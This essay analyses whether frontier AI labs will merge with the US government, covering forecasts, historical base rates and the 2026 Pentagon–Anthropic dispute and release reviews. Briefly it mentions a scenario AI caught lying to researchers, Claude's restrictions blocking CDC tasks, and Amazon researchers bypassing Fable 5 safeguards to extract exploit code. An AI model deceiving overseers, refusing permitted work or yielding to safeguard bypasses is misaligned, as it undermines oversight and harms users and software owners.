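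Electricity is an imperfect comparison, since no power company could use its product to break into the Pentagon's networks. Nuclear weapons are closer in this respect. Private companies make components for them but are not allowed to possess a finished weapon. Aschenbrenner nevertheless preferred to compare AI with military aircraft, which Boeing builds for the government while also selling airliners commercially. That comparison makes his project sound practical, but a lab in Boeing's position would not necessarily meet the decision-rights test for a merger.

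In *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, the US government tries several lesser measures before any merger. When the lab OpenBrain shows the government a model that is nearly as good as the best human hackers, the president considers options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers, technology executives, warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he just adds security requirements to the lab's contract. After China steals the model, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the lab's security team. The United States combines its leading AI projects in only one of the two endings, after researchers have caught OpenBrain's AI lying to them.

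Cheng and Katzke expected the same kind of gradual escalation in reality. They thought a single takeover unlikely because frontier AI is far larger and more commercial than nuclear research was in the 1940s, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Some labs are closely integrated with the rest of a giant company's business. Nvidia, whose chips the labs need, was worth about $3 trillion when they wrote in 2024, and they saw no feasible way for the government to buy it. Seizing such companies would destroy shareholders' wealth, provoke long legal fights and go against decades of American faith in private competition.

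They also thought the government could get the control it wanted without owning the labs. Officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers. In that time they would try milder measures, and how well these worked would affect whether they went further.

One critic replied that economic and legal obstacles would matter little if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence. Cheng and Katzke accepted that full nationalization was possible in that case. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt a sudden change of ownership, but much weaker reason to doubt a merger. A lab could keep all its shareholders while the government approved its leaders, limited its customers and took the right to use its models as it liked.

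### Whether a single project is inevitable

Some people go further than predicting a merger and expect all Western AGI development to end up in one project. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if this were inevitable, it would be better to start designing a good version early. They reply to three arguments that it is inevitable.

The argument from economies of scale is that training will become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Hadshar and Davidson answer that high costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. Suppose training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market brings in $250 billion. Two projects that split the market equally would each earn $125 billion and make a profit, while three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money. Competition may also produce enough innovation to make up for the duplicated work, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

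The argument from a decisive lead is that the first project to automate AI research will improve so fast that nobody can catch up. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk very seriously, but they think governments could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models. Governments could also require the leader to sell cheap access to systems close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips). These sales would limit how far ahead the leader could get.

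One argument for merger is that national security will force officials to centralize AI development. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government can be heavily involved without creating a single project, though they still consider centralization plausible.

These replies work well against the claim that merger is inevitable, but they do little to show that labs will stay independent. Only a government stronger than the leading lab could make it sell its weights to rivals. If no government has that power when one lab pulls ahead, that lab will probably win.

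### What each conclusion needs

The weak conclusion depends on what happens if AI becomes decisive, not on how likely that is. A lower chance of decisive AI reduces the probabilities of merger and corporate independence by the same proportion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the government then has a 90% chance of noticing in time and keeping the upper hand, and that a lab becomes independent in the other 10% of cases. Merger is likelier than independence if, in over 11% of the cases where the government keeps the upper hand, it wants more than regulation and gets a working merger, which is an easy condition to meet. But if the government has only an even chance of keeping the upper hand, merger cannot be likelier than independence, no matter how much officials want it. The weak conclusion therefore depends mainly on the government acting in time and having enough power over the labs. The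 labs' willingness to cooperate also helps, because it makes a merger less likely to wreck the lab.

The strong conclusion, that merger is likelier than regulated private development, requires much stronger assumptions. If AI has a 60% chance of becoming decisive and the government keeps its 90% chance of prevailing, the conclusion holds only if merger follows in more than 87% of the cases where the government prevails. If decisive AI is 90% likely, that threshold falls to about 56%. Drawing the strong conclusion therefore requires confidence both that AI will become decisive and that regulation and contracts will fail to satisfy the state.

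The evidence for the weak conclusion is fairly good, because the US government already pays close attention to frontier models and has shown that it can keep them off the market. The strong conclusion depends on the least certain premise, that regulation will not be enough. Cheng and Katzke give good reasons to expect milder measures first, and some of those measures may work.

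## Forecasts and historical base rates

Forecasters have tried to estimate how likely it is that regulation would satisfy the government. The most careful attempt was a 2025 workshop run by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They knew of no earlier estimate that used a structured forecasting method or drew on people with particular knowledge of the US government.

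### How the workshop worked

The organisers invited 26 of 82 candidates, and 11 took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. The organisers wanted both groups because good forecasters rarely know much about how Washington works, and policy experts are often new to forecasting.

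The three-hour online session followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants first wrote down a probability and their reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then read each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final answers, which the organisers averaged. Unlike the older Delphi method, IDEA doesn't aim for consensus, so the average can hide wide disagreement.

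Participants estimated the chance of a government-led project, assuming that AIR-10, the workshop's name for a system that makes leading AI research teams ten times as fast, first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. Their estimates are therefore higher than the overall chance of such a project succeeding. For example, if AIR-10 had a 70% chance of arriving in the United States by then, an estimate of 34% would imply about a 24% chance of a government-led AIR-10 by the end of 2035.

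### What the participants predicted

The overall average was 34%, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the probability given by an ideal forecaster with all the available information. This range averaged 11% to 61%. Discussion did little to narrow it, and participants' first answers to the main question predicted their final ones very closely.

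The 34% breaks down into five kinds of project:

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization partway through the project | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private lab | 3% |

Four participants favoured a consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies. One added that a consortium might need little public money, since the government could just coordinate labs that already had funding. Rivalry between the companies could make that coordination difficult, though. The consortium category is the broadest of the five.

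A single contractor would have its own reasons to agree. It would already be trying to build AIR-10, and a contract would bring money and perhaps legal protection. It might also fear harsher treatment if it refused. Government laboratories scored low because they are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in staff. Nationalization and compulsion together account for 7 of the 34 percentage points, so participants mostly expected companies to join a government project more or less willingly.

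If a government-led project did build AIR-10, participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would make most of the decisions about training and deployment. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control. The chance of a civilian-led government project is about 18%.

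Participants who expected military control argued that national security would be the main reason for the project, and that Congress is more willing to fund the Pentagon than most other agencies. The arguments against were that the Department of Energy has more supercomputers, and that military control might exclude the foreign researchers on whom the leading labs depend. In the historical cases, military or intelligence agencies controlled an average of 77% of government-led projects across the classes. The organisers did not calculate this figure in time to show participants, who might have given a higher answer than 46% if they had seen it.

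### What the 35 historical cases show

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past cases that share an important feature with the event they want to predict. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 American innovations in five such classes and checked whether a government-led project had produced each one.

| Reference class | Cases it contains | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
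| Past AI developments | Historically significant US models with over 1,000 citations | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions with many uses across the economy | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult technologies that a serious field was trying to build | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

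A plain average of these shares is 52%. The workshop's interactive tool instead gave 59% with all five classes weighted equally, because it used a linear regression. The regression estimates how much each feature, such as very high cost, raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then combines these effects to predict the chance for AIR-10. The 90% interval ran from 21% to 88%, so the estimate is very uncertain.

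The data also depend on when an invention counts as complete. The Wright brothers built their first aeroplane without the government, but by the Second World War military orders dominated the American aircraft industry. The same problem arises with AI, since private labs may build the first AIR-10 while the government leads work on a later, more powerful system.

Eight of the eleven participants said the historical data led them to raise their estimates, and those who named a reference class mentioned megaprojects most often. Even so, their final estimates were far below 59%. Four thought the government would prefer to support private companies, either because it trusts markets or because it lacks expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. One noted that government-led technology projects had become rarer since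 the Cold War.

They had good reason to discount the megaprojects in particular. Governments usually lead very expensive projects because nobody else can pay for them, but 0.1% of US GDP is now only about $30 billion. Harris and Harris cited an estimate of cloud companies' infrastructure spending in 2025 that was ten times as large. The record of past AI developments probably deserves more weight than the other classes because it comes from the same industry, although its citation threshold favours openly published research over the secret models that companies now train.

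### What the Manhattan Project and ARPANET can tell us

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* names two precedents for a consortium: the Manhattan Project and ARPANET, a computer network that led to the internet. In both cases a government agency set the goal and paid for the work, while private companies and universities did much of it. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, but the chemical company DuPont built and operated its plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. For ARPANET, a Pentagon research agency hired the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman to build the machines that connected university computers.

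These examples show that a government can lead a large technical project without employing most of the people who work on it. This makes a consortium or a private contract more plausible than a project inside a government laboratory. The examples also show that a government will pay for risky technology that has an obvious military use or no obvious market.

But neither project had to absorb a successful industry. No company was selling atomic bombs in 1942, and few businesses wanted a national computer network in the late 1960s. An AI consortium would need to bring together rival companies that already have their own models, investors and millions of customers. It would also have to stay together while developing one model after another, whereas the Manhattan Project could reach its goal by building one kind of weapon.

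The two projects also led to very different forms of control. After the war, Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear weapons and the material to make them, but by the mid-1990s private companies had taken over the internet's main American networks. Both count as government-led inventions, so the base rate is weak evidence of who would control AI ten years after its invention.

### Mergers that the 34% leaves out

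The 34% excludes cases where the government closely controls a private lab or acquires a finished model. However, three participants thought officials were more likely to acquire a system once it existed and they had realised its strategic importance. Two similarly thought nationalization would probably follow impressive results from a finished model. The 34% would exclude a government takeover of a lab the day after it completed AIR-10, even though the lab would have lost its independence.

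The choice of AIR-10 as the milestone also affects the forecast. Officials watching for new weapons might find a system that speeds up research unremarkable. One participant wrote, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention", and several thought the government might care more about later systems. If a private lab built AIR-10 and a government project built the first superintelligence two years later, the outcome would count as a "no".

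If a quarter of the remaining 66% were mergers like these, the overall chance of merger would be about 50%, still conditional on AIR-10 arriving by 2035. Some of the 9% for private contractors may not belong in that total, because a contractor that can leave when its contract ends has not merged with the state under the decision-rights test. Unless the omitted cases are rare, though, 34% is too low an estimate of merger in the wider sense.

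### Which of the participants' reasons have held up

In 2025, nationalization and legal compulsion were both outside mainstream political opinion. Three participants said the political climate did not support nationalization, and three said the same of compulsion and thought this was unlikely to change. Within about a year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. According to the Cairo Review, this dispute brought the question of state control into public view, where previously it had come up mostly among AI safety researchers, in classified discussions and in speculative scenarios. President Trump then welcomed government stakes in AI companies, and in August 2026 The Guardian published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

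The participants also expected the public to oppose nationalization. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 US adults in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* reports that 81% in the same survey thought the government should have the power to block the release of AI systems it considers too risky. It is now hard to argue that most Americans would reject public ownership on principle, though supporting a share of the profits does not imply wanting officials to run training. Public ownership was still far from becoming law, and free-market groups such as the R Street Institute continued to argue against government control.

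The low estimate for compulsion may still be right, because the workshop defined it narrowly as forcing a lab to develop AIR-10. Two participants pointed out that companies already want to build such a system, so the government doesn't need to force them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms for using existing models. The government could often use compulsion in disputes of that kind without meeting the workshop's definition.

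The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. If AIR-10 also arrives earlier than experts expect, the government will have less time to start a project before a private lab finishes. This makes the strict kind of merger less likely, even though politicians have become more willing to intervene.

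### Other forecasts

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many forecasters, gave a lower estimate. When the workshop's report came out, they put the chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI" at 13%. On a similar question about the first AGI, their estimate was 10% in October 2024, according to Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), and 11% in October 2026. They also gave an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI.

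The AGI estimate covers projects in any country, so the chance of a US government project should be lower still. The estimate's stability is not very reassuring, because only seven more people made forecasts in those two years and many of the earlier predictions may be out of date. The AGI question also lacks the workshop's 2035 deadline and precise test of government control, so the gap between 11% and 34% partly reflects differences between the questions, not just disagreement about what the government will do.

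Metaculus forecasters nevertheless expected a government to try to build AGI. In October 2026, their median date for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes was February 2028, compared with November 2027 a year earlier (*When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, Anthony, 2020). Their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. These forecasts can be consistent if a large public project starts but a company builds AGI first.

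Forecasts are higher for questions about government control in general. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) showed a 20% chance before 2029, and by June 2026 the estimate was 23%. On Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on future events, the price in March 2026 implied a 37% chance that the government would take operational control of an AI company or project before 2030 (PredictMarketCap, 2026). By June it was 40%, according to Octagon AI. The extra year explains some of the difference from Metaculus. Both questions cover any AI company or project, including minor firms, so the figures overstate the chance that the government will take over a frontier lab.

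Forecasters were also fairly sceptical about permanent control over releases. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) showed a 10% chance of a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. In a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

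None of these questions covers the probability that a lab will become strong enough to refuse the government on a vital matter, so they cannot show directly that merger is likelier than corporate independence. The nearest thing to evidence for independence is a survey of 350 foreign policy experts that Brandt and Segal describe for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep up with AI and that labs were already gaining power relative to the public sector. But a lab could gain much influence over public life and still have to obey orders from the US government.

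## Who decides how models are used: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The dispute that followed is the best available test of whether a frontier lab has to obey its government. It was only about who had the power to set the permitted uses of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon did not ask to direct Anthropic's training, approve its releases or choose its leaders.

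### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

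In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models might remove the concern about weapons, but they would increase the one about surveillance.

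On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon later cited two episodes as evidence that Anthropic was a risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, and nothing indicates the company tried to stop it.

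Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would contradict the risk designation by treating Claude as essential.

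### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Act's best-known power lets the president make a company accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the company must offer the government terms as good as those it gives comparable customers. It may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, finance new production and demand information. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But the president cannot use the Act to take over a company. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

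If the Pentagon had placed a priority order for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold to national security agencies, Anthropic would have struggled to refuse it altogether. It could have argued that its two limits were regular terms of sale, since its commercial customers faced even stricter ones. The government could have answered that its power to allocate services goes further than its power to have its own orders filled first.

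An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic had never sold such a product. The government never issued either kind of order, so no court had to decide. Rozenshtein, the law professor who found that the Act's ambiguities "cut both ways", later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply-chain case.

The power to demand information is much less contentious, and the Biden administration used it in its October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies training models with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. These requirements depended on the president's support, and President Trump revoked the order on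 his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The supply-chain designations

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin noted in her March decision, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that under this rule a company using Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could not be a defence contractor.

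The State Department, the Treasury and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about doing business with it. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in place.

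The formal paperwork came on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws that use the same phrase, "supply chain risk", but define it differently.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
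| What the law protects | National security systems | A broader range of information technology |
| Which court heard the challenge | The federal trial court in northern California | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon had never before applied the law's label to an American company. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, called the 2018 law "rarely used". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

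### What the rival labs accepted

Hegseth's threat was credible only because other labs were willing to supply the military. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". By May, eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

OpenAI's amended agreement prohibited domestic surveillance of US citizens, a limit close to one Anthropic had asked for, so the Pentagon was willing to accept some written restrictions. Its main objection may have been to Anthropic deciding what a restriction meant or when to make an exception, though the published terms are too incomplete to establish this. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so their employers' acceptance of the Pentagon's terms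 did not end disagreement inside the labs.

### Why the courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

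Lin's final ruling, in August, favoured Anthropic on almost every point. She read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage, and found that Anthropic had insisted on a contract term openly. Michael had warned that the company might switch off or alter Claude mid-operation, but neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tested every new version before using it and decided when to install it.

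Lin also found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government had not given Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand, and there was no evidence that it had seriously considered milder measures. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using the technology, because Anthropic had not shown that he lacked the authority.

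A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive, concluding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

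The majority was not persuaded by the argument that installed models cannot change, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. The judges also pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin had given the CDC incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

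Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, means something deliberate and deceptive. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk getting the same label.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief for Anthropic. Its concern is reasonable, because many software licences restrict what a customer may do. But the majority also relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model itself, which ordinary licences don't involve. A later court could use that difference to confine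 the ruling to AI.

The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be correct because the wording differs, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. The same officials made both designations on the same day, based on the same memo, yet Lin concluded that the officials were punishing criticism, while the appeals court concluded that they were responding to a refused contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin's conclusion because it expressly treats the company's public statements as part of the risk. But Anthropic did refuse the term, and that might have led to some kind of exclusion even if the company had said nothing publicly.

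On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed earlier rulings that favored the executive branch.

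Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including its work for civilian agencies, but cautious contractors might still stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which Hegseth had no power to order. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to do so.

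### The June 2026 memorandum

While the cases were under way, Trump's June memorandum addressed the Pentagon's main fear by barring all vendors from disabling or altering military AI without approval. This changes little for a model already running on the Pentagon's networks, since Lin found that Anthropic lacked access to its models there. It would matter more if the military relied on a model running on a company's own servers, because the company could otherwise change or withdraw that model overnight.

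A lab can still decline to supply its next model. But according to the White House fact sheet, agencies are to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several vendors, so a refusal by any one company would do less harm. The memorandum also replaces a Biden-era directive that, in the administration's view, had left the military dependent on single suppliers.

The memorandum resolves neither of Anthropic's two concerns. The fact sheet says national security agencies will never use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans, but Anthropic was worried about surveillance that existing law might allow. On weapons, the memorandum directs Hegseth to issue an updated policy on autonomy. A Pentagon promise to follow the rules on autonomous weapons offers less protection because many of the US limits on those weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

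### Elected government and the right to refuse a sale

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change surveillance law or cut off money for a weapon, but the public has no such control over Anthropic's chief executive. If every AI supplier added its own limits, what the military could do within the law would depend on each company's policies. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work.

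Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen supported Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

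Anthropic's strongest argument is that refusing a sale is not sabotage. At the May hearing its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails, and it would be strange to punish a company for saying its product is not ready to kill people unsupervised.

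These positions are closer than the lawsuits suggest. Both allow the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin's ruling left it free to do so. The government's argument is a good reason to end the contract and, if Claude was deeply embedded in contractors' products, perhaps to order its removal from military systems. It does not justify banning those contractors from using Claude in unrelated work or telling civilian agencies to drop it. Anthropic's argument is weaker when Claude is already part of a system that soldiers rely on, because withdrawing it then has consequences that turning down a new customer does not.

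### How far the pressure worked

The Pentagon never obtained unrestricted use of Claude. It could penalize Anthropic for refusing and give the work to competitors, which gave it strong bargaining power but not the power to command the company. Switching to competitors also meant that the military was giving up a model Hegseth himself had praised.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity and briefed officials at several agencies. On 17 April Amodei had talks with senior White House officials that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports around that time, NASA and the NSA were starting to use Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let more agencies use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)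 reported that in May the administration was defending the supply-chain label while also trying to work out how to adopt the model.

A capable enough model thus gave Anthropic some protection, because officials who wanted to use it had a reason not to treat the company as an enemy. But the agencies wanted it for cyber defence, which was never one of the disputed uses, and Anthropic was willing to supply it. Their cooperation does not show that Anthropic could refuse a demand that the whole government supported.

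Anthropic was able to hold out partly because a court protected it. Customers were already looking for alternatives in March, before Lin's injunction blocked the government's measures. The government later cited the company's growing revenue as evidence that it had not suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after the injunction. A lab that can refuse the state only while judges protect it is relying on the same legal rights as any ordinary company, and has much less power than one that could resist on its own.

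A smaller lab might not survive long enough to win in court. If Henderson is right about the choice facing Anthropic's replacement, the designation could most affect companies that accept the Pentagon's terms without a public dispute.

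## Who decides when models are released: US government review in 2026

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use Claude, other officials took an interest in when labs released their newest models and to whom. Their influence over releases grew quickly between April and July 2026, mostly through requests that the labs had no legal duty to accept. But in September, the White House left the main safety checks to the companies.

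### Mythos and the CAISI agreements

In April Anthropic decided on its own to limit Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that holds back a model in this way "has already conceded the central premise behind state control", because it accepts that some models are too dangerous for an ordinary launch. That goes too far, because a company can judge a product too dangerous to sell freely without agreeing that the government should choose its customers.

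Once Anthropic had a list of approved users, officials could try to influence who was on it. Claw Times relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, partly because of the cyber risk and partly because extra demand might strain the government's own use of the model. The second reason is that of a customer worried about its supply rather than a safety regulator. The White House had no known legal power to enforce its objection, but Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon and had good reason to take it seriously.

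On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), the reviews could affect how and when a model came out, though officials were not blocking releases. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, well below the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought it needed to carry out its part of the AI Action Plan.

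### The executive order of 2 June

In late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on frontier models after inviting leading AI executives. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

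Under the order's text, the 30 days of access come before the lab shares the model with other trusted partners, who would have it before the public. A lab that followed every step could therefore delay its public launch by more than a month. News reports usually described the order as providing 30 days of access before public release.

Every step is voluntary. The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a lab that thought the NSA had wrongly classified its model could not appeal under the order, but it could decline to take part.

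The order states that nothing in the relevant section "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing requirement. That is weaker than barring mandatory licensing, which White House officials later said the order does. The order gave officials no new way to block a model, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies have under existing laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

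The administration said it had finished the detailed framework by its August deadline, but it shared the document only with participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The classified test could show attackers what the models can do, which is a security reason to keep it secret. That reason does not obviously apply to the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and how officials may use a model, which the framework was also supposed to contain.

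### How Commerce took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

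According to JBizNews' *Amazon Security Warning Triggered U.S. Crackdown on Anthropic AI Models* (2026), the government acted after warnings from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

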